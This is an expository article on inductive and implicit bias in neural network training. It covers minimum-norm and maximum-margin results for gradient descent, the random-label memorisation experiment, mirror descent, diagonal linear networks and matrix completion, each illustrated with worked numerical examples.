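# Inductive bias and the choice among neural networks that fit the training data equally well

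## What does it mean for many solutions to fit the training data equally well?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, an engineer collects example inputs with their desired outputs and computes the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits those examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Engineers care mostly about new inputs, so they also compute the test loss, which is the loss on examples they kept out of training. A network generalises when its performance on the training examples carries over to new ones.

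Many networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training examples. Such a network has many fitting solutions, which are settings of the weights that make the training loss zero or as low as it can go. These solutions can give different outputs for new inputs, but they all have the same training loss, so it can't be used to choose among them.

A model that computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 has many solutions that fit equally well if its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with desired output y = 5. The squared-error loss is (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², which is zero everywhere on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5. The settings (1, 2), (0, 2.5), (5/3, 5/3) and (5, 0) all lie on that line. On the new input (1, 0), the model's output is w1, so the four settings predict 1, 0, 5/3 and 5. Longer training would not narrow the choice, because the slope of the loss is zero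 on the whole line and the weights stop moving once they reach it. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2) because each of its steps is a multiple of the training input. The choice of (1, 2) therefore comes from gradient descent and its starting point, since the other settings fit the training example equally well.

### Different weights, different functions

In this small model, different weights always give different functions. Networks with hidden layers also have a more harmless kind of multiplicity, in which different weights compute exactly the same function. A hidden neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs, outputs max(0, z), and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the network's output. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its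 outgoing weights by ten does not change it either. For example, 2·max(0, 3x) and 0.2·max(0, 30x) are the same function of x.

A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, and every neuron has its own free scaling factor. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that this is the complete list, in the sense that no other sufficiently smooth transformation of the whole weight space leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. (Particular settings can have extra slack. If a neuron outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights do not matter.)

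By a rough count, little of the freedom in an over-parameterised network is of this harmless sort. For example, one network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, which sorts small colour images into ten categories, has 1,209,866 weights. Rescaling accounts for one dimension per neuron, which leaves 1,209,354. Even if training had to match exact values for all ten outputs on 50,000 images, those 500,000 equations would leave about 700,000 dimensions free. Moving along these dimensions generally changes what the network computes on other images.

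Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the two cases "parameter" and "functional" non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of data determines the parameters or the function, respectively. They add that the choice among equivalent weights can still matter if training continues later. In the scaling example, an incoming weight of 30 instead of 3 makes the output ten times as sensitive to the outgoing weight, so the same further training changes the two networks differently. Predictions on new inputs, though, depend on which function is chosen from those that agree on the training data.

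### The random-label experiment

It had long been obvious that such functions exist, but an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the problem pressing. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images and there was nothing to learn. They trained standard networks on both the true and the random labels, with the same optimiser settings and no explicit measure against overfitting.

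| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
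| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network memorised all or nearly all of the random labels, then scored about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test. Trained on the true labels, the same network scored 59.80% on the test. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the fraction. So the networks learned whatever signal remained while also memorising the noise.

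They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit arbitrary labels on n training examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects all the inputs onto one direction so that they fall in a row, and gives each example a neuron that switches on just before it. The first neuron's outgoing weight sets the output on the first example. The second neuron outputs zero on that example, so its weight can correct the output on the second without changing the first, and so on down the row. For the CIFAR-10 images as the experimenters cropped them, d is 2,352, so the network needs 102,352 weights.

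The same construction shows that a network can fit the *true* training labels perfectly and still get every test image wrong. Suppose we add 10,000 test images, all with wrong labels, to the training set. A two-layer network with 122,352 weights can fit all 60,000 examples, including the original training set. Gradient descent on the true labels evidently finds a different solution.

### Why the number of weights does not explain it

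Statistical learning theory traditionally explained generalisation by limits on the class of functions that a learner can return. A common measure of a class's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If this is small compared with the number of training examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for all functions in the class at once. It would then hardly matter which fitting solution training reached. But the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at least about as fast as the number of weights, so with a million weights and 50,000 examples the guarantee places no useful limit on the true error.

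Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the results on random labels prevent us from attributing good generalisation to training reaching only a small, low-capacity part of what the architecture can express. A guarantee based only on the class of functions that training can reach has to hold for every source of labels, including a random one. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Any such guarantee must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points on the true labels, with the same architecture, size and optimiser.

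Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had met the same difficulty when they trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They found that 32 hidden neurons were enough for zero training error. If the number of weights governed overfitting, adding more neurons should have raised the test error, but it kept falling. They suggested that the optimisation itself favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights. They also asserted, without measuring it, that the vast majority of the solutions that fit the training data in a large network would overfit horribly. Later researchers tested this by drawing networks at random.

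Not everyone agrees that theory was caught out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, grants that VC dimension fails here but points to older guarantees that treat the functions in a class unequally. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a prior weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one. Then for an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

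true error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

A function that compresses to a short computer file can be given a large prior probability P(h), and the bound does not depend on the number of weights. With n = 50,000, a fitted network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a guaranteed error of at most about 26%. If describing the network takes 32 bits for each of 1.6 million weights, the bound is about 19, which is useless because error cannot exceed 1. This account seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the random-label result, since a network that has memorised random labels should not compress well. But Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The bounds also don't explain why training ends at a compressible solution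 when incompressible ones fit just as well.

### Inductive bias and where it enters

Inductive bias is everything apart from the data that determines which fitting solution a learner reaches. It can be a hard restriction, such as requiring equal weights in the running example, which would leave (5/3, 5/3) as the only solution. It can also be a preference that rules nothing out, which Wilson argues is generally the better design.

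The most visible source is an explicit penalty. Weight decay, for instance, adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In the running example, adding 0.1·(w1² + w2²) moves the best setting to about (0.98, 1.96), which predicts 4.90 on the training example, a slightly worse fit in return for smaller weights. Such penalties help, but Zhang and colleagues found that they are not the main reason for high test accuracy. Weight decay and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

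Architecture matters more in their results. All four networks in the table fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from 50% to 86%. The two most accurate are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The starting weights matter too. In the running example, gradient descent that starts at (5, 0) stays there because the loss is already zero. The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into steps, also matters, as does the noise in training, which comes mostly from estimating the slopes on small random batches of examples. Two otherwise identical runs can end at different weights if the batches arrive in a different order.

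Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the training procedure without any penalty in the loss. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat it as a hidden penalty and look for the term that would have led to the same weights if added to the loss. Early stopping is the standard example. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) and heads toward (1, 2) can be stopped just short of it at (0.98, 1.96), the same weights that weight decay produced, even though the loss contains no penalty.

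Researchers ask about these biases in two situations. In the interpolation regime, many solutions reach the lowest training loss but may differ in test loss, so researchers ask whether training finds one that generalises. In the second situation, many solutions reach the lowest test loss as well but may still differ in other behaviour. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the saturation regime in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. Suppose every training and test input to the small model is a multiple of (1, 2), with the output scaled to match. All four settings then have zero test loss and disagree only on inputs that never occur in the test, such as (1, 0). Researchers study this regime mainly because of language models. The training text for these models is too large to memorise in full, so training and test loss stay close, and a low test loss still leaves some of the models'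 behaviour underspecified. Full saturation is an idealisation that Liu and colleagues could reach only with simplified text.

### No bias suits every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no inductive bias predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all possible labellings. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Four labellings of all eight bowls agree with what it has tasted. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both remaining bowls right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as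 that of any other learner, including one that always bets against the pattern so far.

The average counts every possible world equally, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue amounts to assuming from the outset that learning is impossible. Real problems are not spread evenly over all possible labellings. Their objection leaves intact the more modest claim that no method of drawing conclusions from data alone works in every world, so each method has a bias that suits some problems and not others. In the running example, the true rule might be y = x1 + 2·x2 or y = 5·x1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) returns (1, 2) either way, because the training example is the same. This solution is exactly right under the first rule, but under the second, (5, 0) is right and (1, 2) misses by 4 on the input (1, 0).

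## Which solution does gradient descent reach in a linear model?

A linear model's output for an input x is w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. For such models, mathematicians can prove exactly which fitting solution gradient descent reaches. With squared error, training from zero weights ends at the fitting solution with the smallest norm. With the logistic loss, which is used for classification, the weights never stop growing, but their direction approaches the one with the largest margin.

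### The minimum-norm proof

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the training inputs and y₁, …, yₙ for their desired outputs. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (w·uᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, is

2·(w·u₁ − y₁)·u₁ + … + 2·(w·uₙ − yₙ)·uₙ.

The gradient is a sum in which every term is a number times a training input. A step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so it changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they remain such a combination after every step. The span of the training inputs is the set of all these combinations.

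Now suppose training reaches a fitting solution w* with zero loss, and let v be any other fitting solution. Both give the output yᵢ on uᵢ, so (v − w*)·uᵢ = 0 for every training input. The difference v − w* is therefore at right angles to all the training inputs, and so to every combination of them, including w* itself. By Pythagoras,

|v|² = |w*|² + |v − w*|²,

where |w| is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So v is longer than w*, which means that w* is the minimum-norm solution. It is also the only fitting solution in the span.

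In the running example, the gradient is 2·(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)·(1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, each step halves the error, and the weights move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5), (0.875, 1.75) and so on towards (1, 2). The squared norm of (1, 2) is 5. The other solutions that fit the data have larger squared norms, such as about 5.56 for (5/3, 5/3), 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0).

If the weights don't start at zero, the same argument applies to the distance they travel, so training ends at the fitting solution nearest to the start. For example, if the weights start at (3, 0), training can only add multiples of the training input (1, 2), so it ends at (3.4, 0.8), which predicts 3.4 on the new input (1, 0). The start (3, 0) is the sum of (0.6, 1.2), which lies along the training input, and (2.4, −1.2), which is at right angles to it. Training replaces the first part with (1, 2) and leaves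 the second unchanged. In a model with 1,000 weights and 10 training examples, training leaves the starting weights unchanged along at least 990 dimensions.

The proof assumes that training reaches zero loss. In the running example, it does so for any fixed step size below 0.2, while larger steps make the error grow. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that when training does reach zero loss, neither the step size nor estimating the gradient on random batches changes the endpoint, since every batch gradient is also a combination of training inputs. From a zero start, the result also holds with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. It also holds for any loss that is lowest only when the output equals the desired output.

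An explicit penalty can lead to the same solution. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the best weights under weight decay tend to the minimum-norm solution as the penalty approaches zero. In the running example, reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 times the squared weights moves the best weights to about (0.998, 1.996).

### Classification: the weights grow and their direction settles

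A linear classifier predicts a positive label if w·x is above zero and a negative one if it is below. An example's score is w·x if its label is positive and −w·x if its label is negative, so a score above zero means a correct prediction. The logistic loss on an example with score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)). This loss is 0.31 at a score of 1 and 0.0067 at a score of 5, and it stays above zero at every finite score.

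Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles all the scores and lowers the loss without changing any predictions. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the predictions, and many directions separate the data. Training could in principle keep the first separating direction it reached and only lengthen the weights.

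Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction keeps turning until it reaches the maximum-margin separator. For any linearly separable data, any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. A direction with margin m needs weights of length 1/m to bring the lowest score up to 1, so ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in exceptional ones it grows no faster than ln ln t.

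This happens because the loss has an exponential tail: an example with a high score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−s). An example with score 10 contributes about 22,000 times as strongly as one of equal length with score 20. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors. The weights become a positive combination of these examples, and the starting weights become negligible by comparison.

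A short calculation shows why such a combination has the largest margin. Let the zᵢ be the support vectors, each with its sign flipped if its label is negative. Let w be a vector of length 1 equal to a sum of terms aᵢ·zᵢ with every aᵢ positive, and suppose every support vector is at the same distance m from the boundary. Then 1 = w·w = m·(sum of the aᵢ). Any other vector v of length 1, with margin m′, satisfies v·w ≥ m′·(sum of the aᵢ) = m′/m. But v·w can't exceed 1, so m′ can't exceed m.

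### Why it takes so long

Soudry and colleagues show how slowly the direction of the weights converges, using a single positive example at (1, 0). They use the exponential loss e^(−s), which has the same tail, and take the limit of small steps, so that training is continuous. The first weight then grows at the rate e^(−w1), which gives w1 = ln(t + constant), while the second weight stays fixed. Halving the angle between the weights and the direction (1, 0) therefore requires squaring the training time. If the weights start at (0, 1), the angle is still about 4° at time one million and about 2° at time one trillion.

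In general the training loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t. Getting within a distance γ of that direction therefore takes a number of steps exponential in 1/γ, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

For example, the direction of the weights changes during training on two positive examples, (1, 0) and (2, 3). The model has no offset term, so the boundary passes through the origin. The direction (1, 0) puts the examples at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. No other direction has a larger margin, because (1, 0) is only 1 away from the origin. From zero weights, both examples have a score of zero and contribute equally, so the first step goes along (1, 0) + (2, 3) = (3, 3), the direction (1, 1). With a step size of 0.5, training then proceeds as follows.

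| Steps | w1 | w2 | Angle from (1, 0) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 45° | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 25° | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.89 | 13° | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 8.5 | 0.90 | 6° | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 0.90 | 4° | 0.000002 |

After one step, (2, 3) has a score of 3.75, and the slope of its loss is already 14 times smaller than that of (1, 0). Only (2, 3) can change w2, so w2 stalls near 0.90. Meanwhile, (1, 0) keeps increasing w1, roughly as fast as ln t, so the weight vector turns toward the w1 axis.

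The classifier gets both training examples right from the first step onwards, so none of this shows up in training accuracy. But some predictions on new inputs change. The prediction for (1, −10) switches from negative to positive only after about 16,000 steps, when the training loss is already about 0.0001. The effect of the starting weights also fades slowly. A run that starts at (0, 5) has the same limiting direction, but is still 21° away from it after a million steps.

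Soudry and colleagues conclude that rising held-out loss is not by itself a reason to stop training. If the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one held-out example, the loss on that example grows like ln t as the weights grow, so held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves. In a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, while error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover the whole network, and the gain from the extra training was small compared with the drop in error from 12.4% to 9.1% between passes 50 and 400.

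Vardi reports a proof by Ohad Shamir that the classifier generalises well long before its direction converges, because it already has a large enough margin on a large enough share of the examples.

### The geometry of the steps

The Euclidean norm of the weights depends on how we record the data. Suppose the second input number in the running example is a length, and we record it in units twice as large. The training input becomes (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero ends at (2.5, 2.5). In the old units these weights are (2.5, 1.25), which also fit the training data but predict 2.5 on the input (1, 0) instead of 1. The data contain the same information, but the same step in the second weight now changes the prediction half as much.

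Gunasekar and colleagues turned this into a general principle using mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent strikes a balance: it lowers a straight-line approximation of the loss, at a cost proportional to the squared distance moved. Mirror descent uses a different cost. One chooses a convex function ψ, called the potential, and charges for a move from w′ to w the Bregman divergence

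D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′)·(w − w′),

where ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ. This is the gap at w between ψ and the flat surface that touches it at w′. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) use the same framework to look for the potential behind a given training method. Working out the best step gives the rule

∇ψ(new weights) = ∇ψ(old weights) − step size × gradient of the loss.

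∇ψ(w) moves by combinations of the training inputs, just as w did under gradient descent, so the rest of the proof still applies. If mirror descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point. If it starts where ψ is lowest, this is the fitting solution with the smallest ψ. Setting ψ to half the squared norm recovers gradient descent and the minimum-norm solution.

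A different potential leads to a different solution on the running example. Let ψ(w) be the sum of (wᵢ·ln wᵢ − wᵢ) over positive weights, so that ∇ψ(w) is the list of the weights' logarithms. Each step now multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. If training starts from (1, 1), where ψ is lowest, the logarithms stay in proportion to (1, 2), so w2 = w1². Fitting the example requires w1 + 2·w1² = 5, so training ends at about (1.35, 1.82).

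Gradient descent from (0.01, 0.01) ends at about (0.16, 2.42). This is close to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of weights among the solutions that fit the data with no negative weights. Zhao's formula for the divergence from a start at (α, α) explains this, because it contains the sum of the weights multiplied by (ln(1/α) − 1), and this term dominates as α shrinks.

The principle has limits even in linear models. In steepest descent, another family of methods, each step goes as far downhill as possible for its length, and the user chooses how to measure length. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with squared error and some measures of length, steepest descent can fail to find the fitting solution nearest to the start by the same measure, even with infinitely small steps. The principle also fails for mirror descent when momentum is added in one particular way.

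On separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent behaves better. They prove that it reaches the largest margin by its own measure of length, from any start, provided the steps are small enough. Take a single positive example at (1, 2). Gradient descent tends to the direction (1, 2). Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, tends to (0, 1), the best direction when length means the sum of the absolute weights. The effects of early steps fade because the weights grow without limit, whereas with squared error training stops at a finite point and those effects remain. (Adaptive optimisers such as Adam need separate treatment.)

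### What the classification theorem depends on

The small steps assumed in the original proof are not always necessary. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that with the logistic loss, gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction at any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. Their proof assumes that the support vectors span all the training inputs, though they conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. The two-point example above does not meet the condition, because its only support vector is (1, 0).

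Large steps are riskier with the exponential loss, because its slope has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample with two positively labeled points, such as (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). Starting from weights of (0, 1), one step of size 4 raises the loss from 3.1 to about 2,700. After that, the second weight changes sign at every step and the loss grows without bound.

Large steps can also speed up training. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that a step size of 1/ε reduces the logistic loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). Their theorem covers the loss but not the direction of the weights. The direction can also converge quickly if the steps grow as the loss shrinks. In the one-point example, dividing each step by the current loss makes w1 grow like t instead of ln t.

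The shape of the loss matters more. If its tail fell like 1/s instead of e^(−s), distant examples would keep a fixed share of the gradient however large the weights grew. On the points (1, 0) and (2, 3), the direction of the weights would settle about 16° from (1, 0).

Separable data are essential too. If no weights classify every example correctly, the logistic loss usually has a single lowest point at finite weights, so the training loss alone determines the solution. Gong and Li note that gradient descent with large steps may cycle instead of reaching that point.

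The hardest assumption to drop is linearity. In a linear model, the slope of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, which never changes. In a network with hidden layers this slope depends on the current weights, so the steps no longer stay within one fixed span. (Some deep networks have a weaker margin result of their own.)

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, show that gradient descent can fail to fit the data even in a very small nonlinear network. Their data are the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with positive labels at the ends and a negative one in the middle. The network computes max(0, w·x + b) + max(0, −w·x + b) + g, with trainable weights w, b and g. If training starts at w = 0.5 and b = −1, both hidden neurons output zero on all three points. The gradients for w and b are then zero, so training changes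 only g, and the loss never falls below 1.91.

Every perfect classifier lies in the region where |w| exceeds |b|. If training uses a constant step size and stays in that region, the direction of the weights (|w|, b, g) converges to that of (2, 0, −1), and the boundaries converge to −1/2 and 1/2, halfway between the classes. This is again a maximum-margin solution, but here training can fail to fit the data, depending on the starting weights.

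## How do the architecture and the starting weights change the choice?

Two networks that can express exactly the same functions can still end training at different ones, because gradient descent changes the function only indirectly, by adjusting the weights. We can see this in the running example by writing each weight of the linear model as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training the u's and v's instead. Every pair (w1, w2) is still available. Researchers call this model a diagonal linear network because each input number has its own path to the output.

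### Growth by multiplication

If every u and v starts at the same value α, w₁ and w₂ both start at zero. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢ times its slope with respect to wᵢ, so uᵢ grows in proportion to its current size.

If the steps are very small, the logarithms of u1 and u2 rise in proportion to the training input (1, 2), as in the mirror-descent example that multiplied the weights. So when u1 has grown by a factor of k, u2 has grown by a factor of k², and v1 and v2 have shrunk by factors of k and k², respectively.

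If α is 0.01, u2 has to grow about 158-fold before w2 is close to 2.5. In that time u1 grows only √158-fold, or about 12.6-fold, to 0.126. Its square is 0.016, so training ends near (0, 2.5). If α is 10, u1 only has to move from 10 to 10.025 and v1 from 10 to 9.975 to make w1 equal to 1. The factors 2uᵢ and 2vᵢ hardly change, so training follows almost the same path as in the plain linear model.

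| Start α | Final w1 | Final w2 | Sum of absolute weights | Squared Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 5.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 | 2.508 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 2.4992 | 2.5008 | 6.25 |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact rule for every α. If training with infinitely small steps reaches zero loss, it ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of q(wᵢ/α²), where

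q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so large starting weights favour the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z|·ln|z|. When α is tiny, the logarithm is nearly the same for all non-negligible weights, so training favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In mirror descent terms, q supplies the potential.

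Solutions with a small sum of absolute weights tend to be sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero. This helps if the true rule is sparse too. Woodworth and colleagues consider random inputs with d numbers each, of which only r affect the output. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights generalises well once the number of examples is a modest multiple of r·ln d, whereas the Euclidean solution needs a number of examples proportional to d. This advantage would disappear if the true rule's weight were spread evenly over all the inputs.

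The diagonal shape is essential. In a fully connected linear network with two layers, every hidden neuron receives every input number, so each update to a hidden neuron's incoming weights is a multiple of a training input. If the weights start tiny, the overall weights therefore stay almost within the span of the training inputs. Vardi reports that such a network ends at the Euclidean answer, (1, 2) in the running example. Convolutional linear networks behave like diagonal ones because convolution multiplies each frequency in a signal separately. Training them therefore favours weights that use few frequencies, which may partly explain why the convolutional networks in the random-label experiment generalised differently from the others.

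### How small must the start be?

In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) proved upper and lower bounds on the distance between the trained solution and the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With two layers, as here, the distance shrinks like (α²)^(1−ϱ), where ϱ depends on the data and 0 ≤ ϱ < 1.

We find ϱ by moving away from the sparse solution while keeping the fit. In the running example, raising w1 from 0 to 2 requires lowering w2 from 2.5 to 1.5. The first change adds 2 to the sum of absolute weights and the second subtracts 1, so ϱ is 1/2. The distance therefore shrinks in proportion to α, which matches the table. If ϱ were 1, the two solutions would have the same sum of absolute weights.

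Earlier guarantees were much looser. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give a bound for the version without v's that shrinks only as one over a logarithm. At α = 0.01, the bound allows the sum of absolute weights to exceed the minimum by about 0.18, but the actual excess in the running example is 0.008.

A third layer makes the preference for sparsity much stronger. Each weight is now uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, and uᵢ grows in proportion to its own square, so 1/uᵢ falls steadily, twice as fast for u₂ as for u₁. When 1/u₂ gets close to zero and u₂ shoots up, 1/u₁ has fallen by only half, so u₁ has at most doubled and its cube has grown at most eightfold. If the cubes start at 0.0001, w₁ ends at about 0.0007, compared with 0.016 in the two-layer network whose squares start at 0.0001. Matt and Stöger proved that with three or more layers the distance always shrinks in proportion to the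 starting size of the product.

The difference is largest with noisy data. Matt and Stöger ran experiments with 60 examples of a rule with 300 weights, only 5 of them nonzero. Once they added noise to the outputs, an exact fit needed many more nonzero weights and ϱ rose close to 1. Even when the squares started at 10⁻⁷, the two-layer model estimated the true rule less accurately than the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights did. Deeper models matched that solution's accuracy from larger starting values.

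Training begins slowly when the weights start near zero, and it never begins if every u and v is exactly zero, because all the slopes are then zero. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend the largest starting weights that still produce a network that generalises. Chou and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to train the length and direction of the weights separately. Training the length more slowly gives the same kind of solution as a much smaller start.

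These effects differ from those of weight decay. In a three-layer diagonal network, a penalty on the squared u's and v's would favour solutions with a small sum of |wᵢ|^(2/3), but Woodworth and colleagues show that training from a tiny start tends to the smallest sum of |wᵢ| at any depth of two or more. Training also does not generally find the fitting u's and v's nearest to their starting values, although it would in a linear model. That rule predicts the right solution only in the limits of very small and very large starts.

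### Unequal starts

The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter. If u1 and v1 start at 0.1, and u2 and v2 at 0.0001, the second path still grows faster but has much further to go. By the time u1 has grown 22-fold to 2.2, u2 has grown about 500-fold but is only 0.05. Training ends at about (4.995, 0.0025), close to the opposite sparse solution (5, 0), so the network predicts about 5 on the input (1, 0) instead of about 0.

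*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) gives the general rule that when the starting weights shrink unevenly, training minimises a weighted sum of absolute values, in which a weight that starts much smaller is penalised more heavily. Woodworth and colleagues found that a fixed ratio between the starting weights stops mattering as they all shrink together, so the effect persists in the limit only if the ratio grows.

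In a diagonal network that multiplies an incoming weight by an outgoing one, the product can start near zero even though one of the weights is large. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that strong imbalance between the layers pushes training towards the Euclidean solution, even when the product starts small. In its experiments with a sparse true rule, balanced starting weights gave the lowest test error.

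### Filling in a matrix

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings users have not yet given to films. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (?, 4), gradient descent directly on the four entries, starting from zero, leaves the missing entry at zero because the loss does not depend on it.

The table can also be written as a product UV of two 2 × 2 matrices, which is a two-layer linear network whose weights are the entries of U and V. This network can still produce every table, but the missing entry is now the second row of U times the first column of V, and training changes both of these to fit the other entries. If the weights start close to zero, training fills in a number close to 2, the value that gives the table rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of a single row.

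The reason is again growth by multiplication. Any matrix stretches its inputs by fixed amounts along perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. While UV is still close to zero, the error is the observed table with a zero in the gap, whose singular values are about 4.50 and 0.89. U and V grow along each direction at a rate proportional to that direction's singular value. By the time they have grown 1,000-fold along the first direction, they have grown only about fourfold along the second. Their product is then nearly rank one, and the only rank-one table that fits has 2 in the gap.

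In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured instead that, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, training reaches the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). In the small table, this also puts 2 in the gap, which gives a nuclear norm of 5, compared with about 5.39 for 0. The example therefore doesn't show whether training favors low norm or low rank.

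They had considerable evidence. In one experiment they took 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two, and training a full-size product from small starting weights recovered the matrix well. In a grid of completion problems with 3 × 3 matrices, nearly all the solutions from small starting weights had close to the minimum nuclear norm. They obtained the following results on about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users.

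| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm that fits | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on a product of matrices | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the entries | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Training the product nearly reached the minimum, and its test error was slightly lower. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed similar gaps elsewhere. They thought starting weights above zero or numerical error might explain the gaps, but acknowledged that the conjecture might need to be weakened.

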